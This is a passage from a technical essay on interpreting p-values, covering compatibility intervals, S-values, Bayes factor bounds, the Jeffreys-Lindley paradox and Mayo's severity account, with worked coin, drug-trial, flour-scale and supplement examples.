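Suppose we repeat the calculation for every possible risk ratio and keep those with p-values above 0.05. We keep a ratio if its logarithm is less than 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm of the estimate. The ratios we keep run from 0.40 to 1.00, which is the 95 percent interval. This procedure, called inverting a test, works with any cutoff. A cutoff of 0.25 gives a 75 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.82, and a cutoff of 0.01 gives a 99 percent interval from 0.35 to 1.15.

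Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, justified them by how often they are right in the long run. If all the assumptions hold, 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals that researchers calculate will contain the true value. This rate describes the procedure and isn't the probability that any single interval contains the true value, but readers regularly take an interval from 0.40 to 1.00 to mean that the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range. The confusion dates back to 1934, when Neyman presented the idea to the Royal Statistical Society and Arthur Bowley told him he was not sure that it wasn't "a confidence trick".

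Greenland and his co-authors keep the numbers but call the result a compatibility interval, a name they also prefer to "uncertainty interval". On their reading, the 95 percent interval contains the risk ratios that have less than 4.3 bits of information against them, given the background assumptions. This makes it easier to see how little the limits mean. A ratio of 0.99 is inside the interval and 1.01 is outside, but they fit the data almost equally well. Compatibility also varies widely within the interval, from 0 bits against a ratio of 0.63 to more than 4 bits against ratios near the limits.

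Rovetta considers the hypothesis that the drug raises the risk by 20 percent and notes that the data must supply more than 4 bits of information against it, since 1.20 is outside the interval. This is correct, but the interval alone doesn't show how much more. Direct calculation gives 7.4 bits, and the difference is equivalent to about three more heads in a row.

### The p-value curve

A p-value curve can show all of this at once. The horizontal axis shows every possible risk ratio, and the height of the curve above each one is its p-value. For the side-effect data, the curve rises to 1 at the estimate of 0.63 and falls away on both sides. A horizontal line at a height of 0.05 crosses it at 0.40 and 1.00, and a line at 0.25 crosses it at 0.48 and 0.82. Amrhein and Greenland describe the curve as a stack of intervals, with the widest at the bottom and the estimate, a zero percent interval,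 at the top. They repeat the statistician Stephen Senn's remark that we should have no confidence at all in such estimates, even though the data fit them best.

The curve also separates the size of an effect from the amount of data, which a single p-value is criticized for mixing up. The peak shows the estimated size, and the width shows how much random error there is. Suppose a study with four times as many patients gave the same estimate of 0.63. The standard error would be half as large, the 95 percent interval would shrink to between 0.50 and 0.79, and there would be about 14 bits against "no effect" instead of 4.4. Someone who saw only the two p-values for "no effect" might think the second study had found a stronger drug, but both curves would peak at 0.63.

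Rafi and Greenland stress that the curve shows how compatible each value is with the data, not how plausible it is. It is not a probability distribution, although it looks like one. Its height is 1 at 0.63 and 0.31 at 0.80, and the probabilities of separate hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1.

Statisticians have recommended p-value curves since at least the 1950s, but few researchers have adopted them. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who argued against significance testing in medical journals in the 1970s, thinks p-values work well when plotted as curves. Rothman (2021), in *Rothman Responds to "Surprise!"*, is more tentative about S-values but considers them worth trying if they could move researchers away from significance testing. The two tools don't depend on each other, since a p-value curve discourages attention to a single threshold whether or not its vertical axis is in bits.

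### When a narrow interval is bad news

An interval made by inverting a test can be narrow because the model barely fits the data, although most readers take a narrow interval as a sign of precision. The statistician Andrew Gelman has raised this objection for years. As a doctoral student, he tried to fit a published model for reconstructing images and found that no parameter value passed the test, so the interval was empty. He didn't mind that, since the model was wrong. But if the model had only just passed, he explains in *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals* (2013), the interval would have been tiny, and readers would have thought that the parameter was known very precisely.

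This is easiest to see with two scales that weigh the same bag of flour. Each has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 gram. To test a hypothetical weight, we square its distance from each reading and add the two squares, much as Pearson did. If the hypothetical weight is correct, the total exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time, so the 95 percent interval contains every weight with a total below 5.99.

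| Readings (grams) | 95 percent interval | Highest p-value for any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100.0 and 100.0 | 98.3 to 101.7 | 1 |
| 98.5 and 101.5 | 99.1 to 100.9 | 0.11 |
| 98.3 and 101.7 | 99.7 to 100.3 | 0.06 |
| 98.2 and 101.8 | empty | 0.04 |

As the scales disagree more, the interval narrows and then suddenly disappears. This happens because the test combines finding the best-fitting weight with checking whether any single weight could explain both readings. Gelman thinks analysts should estimate parameters within a model and check separately whether the model fits.

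He accepts that inversion works well for many ordinary tests, including the one behind the side-effect interval. That interval adds a margin on each side of the estimate, so it can never be empty, but this also means it can't reveal a bad model. If we test only the average of the two readings, the interval for the flour is 98.6 to 101.4 grams in every row of the table. It would be the same if the scales read 90 and 110, even though at least one of them would clearly be wrong. Similarly, the p-value of 1 for a risk ratio of 0.63 follows from the method and is not evidence that the background assumptions hold.

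Morey and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, found the problem in a method that psychologists use to estimate how much of the variation in people's scores is due to the group they are in. In their example, three groups of ten people had average scores so similar that the p-value for "no difference" was 0.84. The 68 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.01, as if the study had shown that the groups explained at most 1 percent of the variation. Thirty people are too few for an estimate that precise, and a Bayesian interval for the same data was much wider. If the average scores had been very slightly closer together, the 68 percent interval would have been empty. They note that the p-value was more informative than the interval here, because it changed gradually as the interval shrank to nothing.

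Gelman later applied the objection to compatibility intervals. In a discussion under his blog post *We should only let data speak for themselves when they have learned*, he asked what users should do when such an interval is very narrow, since this could mean either that they have estimated the parameter precisely or that hardly any value fits. Greenland replied that a narrow interval shows only that few members of the family of models under consideration meet the cutoff, not that the estimate is precise. If none do, he would conclude that the family is unsuitable for the problem. If the interval is so narrow that errors in the assumptions could matter as much as random error, he would move to a more general family.

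This is a consistent answer, and it fits the unconditional reading of p-values. It works less well for the psychologists' interval. When the groups don't differ and every assumption holds, 16 percent of studies produce a p-value above 0.84, which makes the 68 percent interval empty. Someone who gave up the model family whenever this happened would often abandon a correct one. A 95 percent interval would be empty in only 2.5 percent of such studies, so an empty interval at that level is a better warning.

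A reader of Gelman's 2013 post suggested plotting the test result for every parameter value, which deals with most of the difficulty. For the flour, the curve peaks at 1 when the scales agree and at only 0.06 when the interval has almost closed, so nobody looking at the graph would mistake the second case for a precise measurement. Gelman replied that researchers don't generally do this. They report the interval, and readers take its width as a measure of how much is known. Christian Hennig, another statistician, defended narrow and empty intervals as long as readers take them only as sets of values consistent with the data. Gelman agreed that Bayesian intervals can also be implausibly narrow when the data contradict the model, although they are never empty. Gelman was still warning about inverted tests in *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024).

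### How many bits are enough

The other technical objection is that the bits scale has no point at which information becomes strong. Rovetta accepts this. We can calculate that a result gives 4.3 bits of information against a hypothesis, but whether that is a lot depends on the situation. He gives the example of tossing a coin to check whether it is fair. If he were only curious, he might suspect a bias after four or five heads in a row, but if a false accusation would have serious consequences, he might wait for seven or eight.

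The drug developer must likewise judge whether the 7.4 bits against a 20 percent increase in risk are enough to rule out harm. They may not be if the side effect is deadly and other treatments exist, but they may be more than enough if stopping development would deprive patients of the only treatment. The answer also depends on how far the developer trusts the background assumptions. Rovetta compares this judgement to choosing α in the Neyman-Pearson approach, except that it is a matter of degree and has no fixed threshold.

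P-values have no natural threshold either, so the S-value is no worse in this respect. But if no number of bits is high or low in itself, the comparison with four coin tosses can't show that 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, is a weak standard. Rafi and Greenland also contrast the information in most p-values with the thousands of bits in a phone directory, but those bits measure the space needed to store the directory, not evidence against a hypothesis. Particle physicists have better reasons for demanding nearly 22 bits, as do geneticists who scan the whole genome and demand nearly 27, because false discoveries in both fields are common and have serious consequences unless the standard is very strict.

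Each p-value corresponds to exactly one S-value, so any threshold on one scale is also a threshold on the other. A journal that replaced "p below 0.05" with "at least 5 bits" would require a p-value of about 0.03 or less, and it would reject a result with 4.9 bits as arbitrarily as it now rejects one with p = 0.06.

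## P-values and the probability that a hypothesis is true

Neither a p-value nor an S-value gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. Bayesian statisticians think researchers want this probability and are misled when they use a p-value in its place. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher assigns the hypothesis a probability before seeing the data (the prior probability) and uses the data to revise it into a posterior probability. For many common tests, the posterior probability is much higher than the p-value. Sometimes the data make a hypothesis more probable even though the p-value is small.

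### Bayes' theorem and the 60 heads

The rule for revising the probability is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The theorem is:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Bayes factor = P(data, if H is true) / P(data, if H is false)

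A Bayes factor above 1 raises the probability of H, and one below 1 lowers it. Both probabilities in the ratio are calculated as if the background assumptions were true, so a Bayesian analysis depends on those assumptions as much as a p-value does.

For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the top of the ratio is the probability that a fair coin gives exactly 60 heads, 0.0108. The bottom depends on how probable the analyst assumes each possible bias to be, because "the coin is not fair" doesn't specify the chance of heads. One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Every total from 0 to 100 heads then has the same probability, 1/101 or 0.0099. The Bayes factor is 0.0108/0.0099, or about 1.1. The 60 heads make it slightly more probable that the coin is fair, although the p-value of 0.057 is close to the usual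 threshold for rejecting fairness.

Few people would think a coin is as likely to have a 5 percent chance of heads as a 55 percent chance. If the analyst considers only chances of heads between 40 and 60 percent, and treats them as equally probable, an unfair coin has a probability of about 0.025 of giving exactly 60 heads. The Bayes factor then falls to 0.43, which counts against fairness.

| Prior probability that the coin is fair | Posterior, if any bias is possible | Posterior, if biases lie between 40 and 60 percent |
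|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The p-value is 0.057 in every row, so a reader can't use it to choose among these probabilities. Two analysts who agree on the data and on every assumption behind the p-value can still reach Bayesian probabilities of 0.05 and 0.91, because they disagree about how often coins are unfair and how unfair such coins tend to be.

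### A floor under the probability

Some statisticians have looked for conclusions that don't depend on the choice of prior. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, calculated the lowest posterior probability that any prior in a wide class could give, for bell-curve data and for counts like the number of heads. These minimums were still much larger than the p-values. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, gave a formula that needs only the p-value. If p is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is at least

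−e × p × ln(p)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.

| p-value | Lowest Bayes factor for the null | Lowest posterior probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

A result with p = 0.05 therefore shifts the odds against the null by a factor of 2.5 at most. Someone who began with even odds should still give the null a probability of at least 0.29. To end up with a probability of 0.05, that person would have had to start with a probability of about 0.11 or lower.

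The derivation treats the p-value itself as the data. When the null is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. When it is false, small p-values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues describe this with the density a × p^(a−1), where a is between 0 and 1 and a smaller a puts more of the p-values near zero. The Bayes factor is 1 divided by this density. To find the lowest possible Bayes factor, we choose the a that makes the density as high as possible at the observed p-value, which is a = 1/ln(1/p). For p = 0.05, a is about 0.33 and the density is 2.46, so the lowest Bayes factor is 1/2.46, or about 0.41. Averaging over several values of a can't give a higher density than the best single value, so this minimum holds for every prior on a.

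The formula requires three conditions. First, the null hypothesis must be precise, such as an effect of zero or so close to zero that the study couldn't detect the difference. Second, the p-value must be valid, meaning that all values are equally likely under the null. Third, when the null is false, p-values must be concentrated near zero in such a way that, of those below any cutoff, the share below half that cutoff doesn't shrink as the cutoff gets smaller. The coin only roughly meets the second condition, because a count of heads can produce only certain p-values. For the coin, the formula gives a floor of 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 in the calculation with biases between 40 and 60 percent.

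Some priors give a posterior probability below 0.29 at p = 0.05. For normally distributed data, priors that peak at zero and fall off evenly on both sides give almost the same lower bound as the formula. Priors that are symmetric but need not peak at zero can lower the Bayes factor to 0.29 and the posterior probability to 0.23. They reach these values only by putting all the alternative's probability on two effect sizes, equally far above and below zero, chosen to fit the observed result. Sellke and colleagues think the class of all symmetric priors is much too large to be sensible.

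The posterior probability is usually well above the floor. *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) gives an example with ten observations, even prior odds and a conventional prior for the effect size. A p-value of 0.021 corresponded to a posterior probability of 0.28 for the null, compared with the formula's floor of 0.18. A p-value of 0.0037 corresponded to 0.11, compared with a floor of 0.05.

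### Why p-values near 0.05 are weak

Sellke and colleagues show the same thing without putting a prior probability on any single hypothesis. They imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect, and look only at the trials with p-values very close to 0.05. At least 23 percent of those trials, and typically about half, tested drugs with a negligible effect. For p-values close to 0.01, the share is at least 7 percent and typically about 15 percent.

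When a drug has no effect, 1 percent of trials produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. Trials of drugs that work don't produce p-values in that range much more often. If a drug's true effect is two standard errors, 3.7 percent of its trials do, which is about the maximum for any effect size. If the effect is four standard errors, most trials produce much smaller p-values and only about 0.5 percent fall in that range, fewer than for a drug with no effect.

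These figures apply to p-values near 0.05, not to all p-values below it. Among all trials with p below 0.05, the minimum share of useless drugs is only 4.8 percent, because that group also includes very small p-values. A researcher who reports p = 0.049 as "p < 0.05" makes one of the weakest results in the group indistinguishable from the strongest.

The shares also depend on how many of the drugs worked. Berger cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the null hypotheses tested in epidemiology are true. If so, at least 72 percent of the findings with p near 0.05 would be false. The estimate is uncertain, and some epidemiologists doubt that effects in their field are ever exactly zero.

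*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) proposes that researchers report the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one. Before the data come in, these odds are the power of the test divided by α. For the Neyman-Pearson rule for the coin, they are about 46 to 3.5, or 13 to 1, when the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. After the data come in, researchers report the Bayes factor for the actual result instead. If the coin lands heads 61 times, the odds against fairness are 11 to 1 when the only alternative is the 60 percent coin, but only 1.4 to 1 when every bias is equally probable.

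### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

With enough data, a p-value and a Bayes factor can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, named after Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayesian tests, and Dennis Lindley, who described the paradox in 1957.

Suppose a researcher takes n measurements, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and tests whether the true average is zero. If it isn't zero, the researcher's prior for it is a bell curve centred on zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. Let z be the distance of the observed average from zero in standard errors. The Bayes factor for the null is

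√(1 + n) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)]

Now take three studies of different sizes that all have z = 1.96, and therefore p = 0.05:

| Measurements | Observed average | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.94 |

The third result is statistically significant, yet it multiplies the odds of the null against the alternative by 15. With 10,000 measurements, the null predicts an average within about 0.02 of zero, and the observed average is at the edge of that range. The alternative as a whole spreads probability over averages from about −2 to 2, so an average near 0.02 is even less probable under the alternative than under the null.

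The result depends on the width of the prior under the alternative. If the researcher's prior had a standard deviation of 10, a study with 100 measurements would give the same Bayes factor of 15, because widening the prior tenfold has the same effect as collecting 100 times as much data. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the Bayes factor with 10,000 measurements would be about 0.5, and the data would count against the null. A researcher who chooses a very wide prior to seem impartial therefore heavily favours the null, perhaps without meaning to.

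It also matters whether the effect could be almost exactly zero. Sellke and colleagues point out that a null of "exactly zero" is a good approximation to "negligible" only if the negligible effects are smaller than about a quarter of a standard error. That allows true averages up to 0.08 from zero with ten measurements, but only up to 0.0025 with 10,000. Many hypotheses are therefore close enough to zero for a small study but not for a very large one, where the Bayes factor of 15 applies to an effect of exactly zero rather than to the hypothesis of interest.

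Large studies pose another problem for both p-values and Bayes factors. Greenland and Poole (2013) quote Lindley's warning that precision can increase without limit but accuracy can't, because measurements contain undetected biases. In the largest study, an instrument bias of 0.02 would account for the whole result. The p-value would then reflect a failure of the background assumptions, and the Bayes factor would compare two hypotheses that both omit the bias.

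The table is not paradoxical on the compatibility account. Given the assumptions, all three studies provide 4.3 bits of information against an average of zero, but this does not measure how probable zero is. A p-value curve would also distinguish the studies clearly. The 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 1.24 with ten measurements and from 0 to 0.04 with 10,000, so a reader could see that any effect in the largest study must be tiny. But anyone who thought beforehand that the null had a serious chance of being true, and who accepts the wider prior, should now believe it more firmly, and neither the p-value nor the curve would show this.

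### When the two numbers agree

The disagreement between p-values and posterior probabilities often disappears when the hypothesis is only about an effect's direction, not whether the effect is exactly zero. In the coin example, a uniform prior over every possible bias, with no extra probability for exact fairness, gives a posterior probability of 0.023 that the coin's probability of heads is at most one half. The one-sided p-value, the probability that a fair coin gives 60 heads or more, is 0.028.

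If the estimate follows a bell curve and the prior is flat, treating all values of the effect as equally probable, the one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the true effect is on the other side of zero from the estimate. The p-value is the area of the tail beyond the estimate on a curve centred on zero, and the posterior probability is the area of the tail beyond zero on a curve centred on the estimate. These areas are equal because the curves have the same width and each tail starts at the same distance from the centre.

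George Casella and Roger Berger (not the James Berger who worked on the formula) gave a more general version in 1987. For broad classes of priors that give the two directions equal weight, they looked for the lowest posterior probability a one-sided hypothesis could have. It equalled the p-value in many of these classes and was lower in others. The large gap between p-values and posterior probabilities comes from putting a block of prior probability, called a spike, on a single value.

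Greenland and the epidemiologist Charles Poole used this agreement to give p-values a Bayesian meaning. They suggested halving the usual two-sided p-value for "no effect" and reading the result as a probability that the estimate is in the wrong direction. In the side-effect example, the estimated risk ratio is 0.63 and the p-value for no effect is 0.048. With a flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio, the probability that the drug raises the risk is therefore 2.4 percent.

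A flat prior is unrealistic here because it treats a hundredfold increase in risk as no less plausible than a small one. Greenland and Poole therefore presented half the p-value as a lower bound, the smallest probability that a prior can give if it peaks at no effect and falls away symmetrically on both sides. Suppose the drug developer had been 95 percent sure, before the study, that the risk ratio was between 0.40 and 2.50. If that prior is a bell curve on the log scale, the probability that the drug raises the risk is 3.9 percent. With a range of 0.63 to 1.58, it would be 8.1 percent.

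Gelman accepted the mathematics but doubted its practical value. He had once read p-values this way himself, but had come to distrust probabilities calculated from priors that contain almost no information. In his view, researchers who want realistic probabilities need informative priors, and those who use broad priors systematically overstate the chance of very large effects. One of his examples was an experiment that seemed to show extrasensory perception. Reading its small p-value as a probability would make the effect look nearly certain.

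Greenland and Poole replied that half the p-value looks too extreme only to readers who forget that it is a lower bound. They used two experiments that Gelman had described, with estimates of 25 and 10 and a standard error of 10 in each. The probability that the true effect is negative is at least 0.6 percent in the first and at least 16 percent in the second. The second bound is more informative. This reading answers the complaint about extreme numbers, but it also means that p-values give less information about the probability as they get smaller, and the very small ones that researchers value most give almost none.

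They agreed with Gelman that half the p-value would be useless as a guide to extrasensory perception, because generations of studies support a strong prior there. They worried more about strong priors without such support. Jeffreys, for example, insisted that continents don't drift, and Fisher that the link between smoking and lung cancer could easily have another explanation. An analysis with a weak prior at least shows readers how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the analyst's opinions.

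The two numbers are similar but mean different things. The 0.028 is how often a fair coin would give 60 heads or more, and it doesn't depend on a prior. The 0.023 is how strongly someone with a particular prior should believe that the coin doesn't favour heads, so it changes with the prior. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Why I am not a “dualist” in the sense of Sander Greenland* (2013), calls it the worst of both worlds to present p-values as posterior beliefs while judging Bayesian methods by their long-run performance.

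### Do p-values overstate the evidence?

Critics often say that p-values overstate the evidence against the null. Many readers take a value of 0.05 to mean odds of 19 to 1, but by the −e p ln(p) bound, the data can multiply the odds against the null by at most about 2.5. Greenland, in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* (2019), replies that the overstatement comes from researchers who believe 0.05 is enough evidence to reject a hypothesis, not from p-values themselves. He thinks S-values can correct this belief without Bayesian ideas, because a p-value of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits of information against the hypothesis.

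The critics largely agree about the cause of the overstatement. Berger attributes it to people mistaking p-values for error probabilities. Sellke and colleagues also describe a fallacy in how people interpret p-values, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They call the long-standing textbook approach of teaching the correct definition with a warning against misreading it "an abysmal failure", and they would rather give researchers a number that is harmless when misread. If even odds were a reasonable starting point, someone who mistakes the 0.29 in Sellke and colleagues' table for the probability of the null still has a defensible lower bound on that probability.

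S-values don't fully solve the problem, because readers can easily mistake their bits for a shift in the odds. Suppose a coin suspected of having two heads lands heads four times in a row. The S-value is 4 bits, and the odds that the coin is two-headed rather than fair also rise by a factor of 2^4, or 16. A p-value of 0.05 also comes to about 4 bits, but a shift of 2.5 to 1 in the odds is only 1.3 bits. A reader who treats the two results as equally strong reasons to doubt the null would still overstate the evidence from the p-value of 0.05.

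The strength of the charge depends on whether the null should be given a spike of prior probability. Greenland and Poole argue that it rarely should in health and social research, outside a few specialties such as genomics, because there is seldom any scientific evidence that an effect is exactly zero. Without a spike, a small p-value can be a fair guide to the direction of an effect. The charge is strongest where most of the effects being sought are absent or negligible, as in a search through thousands of genes or a screen of untested compounds. In those fields, a journal that treats p = 0.05 as proof will publish many false findings, however its editors interpret p-values.

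Sellke and colleagues do recommend their formula for one task close to the compatibility account, which is checking whether data fit a model when the researcher has no particular alternative in mind. Without a specific alternative, the researcher can't calculate the denominator of a Bayes factor. The formula still gives a lower bound on the Bayes factor because it covers a wide range of possible alternatives.

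### Compatibility as a probability

Two recent papers apply the word "compatibility" to Bayesian results. In *Probabilistic inference when the population space is open*, Bowater (2024) distinguishes relative compatibility, which is how well a model fits the data compared with other models, from absolute compatibility, which is how well one model fits on its own. He argues that the natural measure of relative compatibility is the probability of the model given the data. P-values are the usual measure of absolute compatibility, which he considers "neither meaningful nor useful".

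In Bowater's main example, a process produces numbers from a uniform distribution, equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 unit of an unknown average. The hypothesis is that the average is zero, and the process produces 0.9999999. The p-value is one in ten million, because if the hypothesis is true, almost every number the process could produce is closer to zero. But under the hypothesis, 0.9999999 has the same probability density as any other number in the range, including zero. Its density would be no higher if the average were 1. Bowater concludes that someone who thought beforehand that the average might be zero has no reason to consider that less likely now.

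He is right about the probability, and the example is a good warning against reading a p-value as a measure of plausibility. It is less damaging to the compatibility account, because Greenland had already conceded this point to Lavine. If the analyst ranked the possible results by probability density instead of distance from the average, every number in the range would have a p-value of 1.

Bowater also argues that a hypothesis that was impossible from the start must be completely incompatible with any data, whatever the p-value, and he accuses Greenland of overlooking this. The argument works only if "compatible" means "possibly true". On Greenland's definition, data can be compatible with a model that everyone knows is false. For example, the hypothesis that a real coin is exactly fair is almost certainly false, but 50 heads in 100 tosses is still the result it predicts.

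Another of Bowater's points is harder to answer. He thinks that when people say some data obviously couldn't have come from a certain model, they are comparing that model with others that would explain the data better, even if they believe they are judging it alone. For example, the physicists whose neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light knew that equipment can be faulty. It is hard to say how seriously they would have taken the discrepancy if no other explanation had been conceivable.

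Rovetta instead applies the cautious language of compatibility to Bayesian intervals. He regards a Bayesian analysis as a frequentist one with additional assumptions, the priors. Even a frequentist analyst makes a prior judgement when choosing one model from the many available, because the analyst must decide that it is credible enough to use. A 95 percent posterior interval contains the true value with 95 percent probability only if the model and the prior are both right, and the interval doesn't show whether they are. He therefore suggests calling it a "Bayesian compatibility interval", a range of values reasonably compatible with the data and the prior information under the analyst's procedure.

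For the side-effect study, a developer who had been 95 percent sure that the risk ratio was between 0.40 and 2.50 would get a posterior interval from 0.46 to 1.04. This is similar to the ordinary interval, 0.40 to 1.00, because the prior contains much less information than the data. Rovetta warns that stronger priors can largely determine the result in advance, especially when they come from experts whose opinions reflect a biased literature. He gives priors with a spike at zero as a notable example, since the analysis can seem to support the null mainly because the analyst put that support into the prior.

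The new name works less well when the prior and the data disagree. Suppose a baker is confident that a bag of flour weighs 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and a scale with random errors of the same size reads 110. If both follow bell curves, the 95 percent posterior interval is 103.6 to 106.4 grams. Every weight in it is at least 3.6 standard deviations from both the reading and the baker's prior estimate. These weights are the best compromise between the two, but it would be odd to call them compatible with either. The baker can detect the conflict by calculating a p-value for the reading, with the prior included in the model. Under that model, the probability of a reading at least 10 grams away from 100 is less than one in a hundred billion.

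## The case for reading p-values as error rates

Bayesians think the compatibility account leaves out the probability of the hypothesis. Error statisticians don't want that probability, but they think the account leaves out how the researcher got the result. On their view, a p-value of 0.02 is informative because it comes from a procedure that would rarely produce so small a value if there were no effect. If the procedure often produces such values even without an effect, the p-value means little. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this position in the most detail. In *Statistical significance and its critics*, Mayo and Hand (2022) defend it against recent reformers and borrow a description of significance tests as the "first line of defense against being fooled by randomness".

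### Two errors and the power to avoid one of them

Suppose 100 people take a food supplement for a month, and a researcher wants to know whether it makes people gain weight. The numbers here come from Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*. Individual weight changes have a standard deviation of 2 kg, so the standard error of the average is 2/√100, or 0.2 kg. The target hypothesis is that the true average gain, μ, is zero or less. The researcher will reject it if the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is 0.39 kg.

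The probability of a Type I error (α), which here means rejecting the hypothesis when the supplement causes no gain, is at most 0.025. The power of the test, and so the probability of a Type II error (missing a real gain), depends on how large the true gain is:

power at μ₁ = P(average > 0.39, if the true gain is μ₁)

| True average gain | Power | Probability of a Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | 0.17 | 0.83 |
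| 0.4 kg | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 kg | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A study of this size would miss a true gain of 0.4 kg almost half the time. The researcher would need about 262 people to have 90 percent power to detect it.

Suppose the observed average gain is 0.4 kg, two standard errors above zero. The one-sided p-value is 0.023. Read as an error rate, this means that a researcher who rejected the hypothesis whenever the average gain was at least 0.4 kg would wrongly reject it in at most 2.3 percent of studies of supplements that cause no gain.

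Neyman justified such rules by their long-run results, as a factory might justify a rule for rejecting shipments of bolts. Critics reply that long-run results are irrelevant to a scientist with a single study. Mayo and Spanos answer with the example of George, who weighs himself before and after a trip to Paris. He uses several scales, each sensitive enough to register a small potato in his hand, and none shows a change. We conclude that George gained almost nothing because at least one of the scales would have shown a larger gain, not just because people who trust such scales are seldom wrong. Error rates likewise matter to a single study because they describe what its method could have detected.

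The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends tests as a practical way to stop authors from reporting random noise as an effect. He doesn't insist on an α of 0.05, and he and many co-authors have argued that researchers should choose and justify α for each study. Neyman and Pearson weren't rigid about thresholds either. In 1928 they doubted that learning a p-value was really 0.03 or 0.06 instead of 0.05 would ever change anyone's judgement (quoted by Mayo and Hand).

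### Severity

Mayo and Hand set a minimal requirement for evidence. Data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have revealed its flaws, if it had any. Severity measures how well a result meets this requirement. A claim passes a severe test when two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

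Take the claim that the supplement causes an average gain of more than 0.2 kg. The observed average of 0.4 kg agrees with it, so the first condition holds. To check the second, suppose that the claim is false and the true gain is 0.2 kg or less. Of those values, 0.2 kg is the one most likely to produce an average as high as 0.4 kg, so it gives the lowest severity:

severity = P(average ≤ 0.4, if μ = 0.2) = P(Z ≤ (0.4 − 0.2)/0.2) = P(Z ≤ 1) = 0.84

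where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same calculation works for other claims. The last column below gives the ordinary two-sided p-value for the boundary value itself.

| Claim about the average gain | Severity | p-value for the boundary value |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 kg | 0.98 | 0.046 |
| More than 0.2 kg | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| More than 0.4 kg | 0.50 | 1 |
| More than 0.5 kg | 0.31 | 0.62 |
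| More than 0.8 kg | 0.02 | 0.046 |

A gain of exactly 0.5 kg fits the data well, and better than a gain of 0.2 kg does. But the data are poor evidence that the gain is more than 0.5 kg, because if it were exactly 0.5 kg, the study would produce an average of 0.4 kg or higher 69 percent of the time. A reader who learned only that 0.5 kg is highly compatible with the data might miss this.

The severity figures contain no information beyond what is in a curve of one-sided p-values. The severity of "more than 0.2 kg", for example, is 1 minus the one-sided p-value for "0.2 kg or less". Mayo adds a rule for which claims the figures justify, and she requires the figures to describe the procedure the researcher actually followed.

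The rule also applies to results that aren't significant. An average gain of 0.3 kg would have fallen short of the cutoff, but it wouldn't have shown that the supplement has no effect. The severity of "the gain is at most 0.2 kg" would be only 0.31, because a supplement that caused a gain of just over 0.2 kg would usually produce an average below 0.3 kg. The severity of "at most 0.6 kg" would be 0.93, so the researcher could reasonably rule out larger gains. Neyman similarly warned the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1955 that it is dangerous to treat a failure to reject a hypothesis as confirmation of it if the test had little chance of detecting an important effect.

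Severity is easy to confuse with power. In *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), Mayo compares a powerful test to a fire alarm. If a house is fully ablaze, the alarm will almost certainly go off, but an alarm going off doesn't mean the house is probably ablaze. *How not to turn power on its head* (2026) applies this to a clinical trial with 80 percent power to detect a benefit of 1 unit. The standard error is about 0.35, and the result is significant if the observed benefit reaches 0.7. Medical researchers sometimes take a significant result from such a trial as good evidence that the benefit is at least 1. If the observed benefit only just reaches 0.7, the severity of that claim is 1 minus the power, or 0.20.

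### Agreement without a test

To an error statistician, a claim has passed a severe test only if the data agree with it and the test would probably have found disagreement had the claim been false. Compatibility meets only the first condition. If every scale had jammed at George's old weight, the readings would agree perfectly with the claim that he gained nothing, but they would be no evidence for it, because they would have been the same however much he had gained.

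Greenland agrees that compatibility is not support. The dispute is about whether researchers should go beyond reporting compatibility, and Mayo and Hand think they should. They mainly criticise a 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician*, which told researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant" and to ignore thresholds when choosing which results to highlight. They also criticise a *Nature* article from the same year, in which Amrhein, Greenland and Blake McShane called on scientists to retire statistical significance and report compatibility intervals. Mayo and Hand ask what justifies singling out the values in a 95 percent interval. If the reason is that such intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time, the reformers are relying on the long-run performance they associate with quality control. If the interval is only a description, there is no assurance that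 such intervals usually contain the true value.

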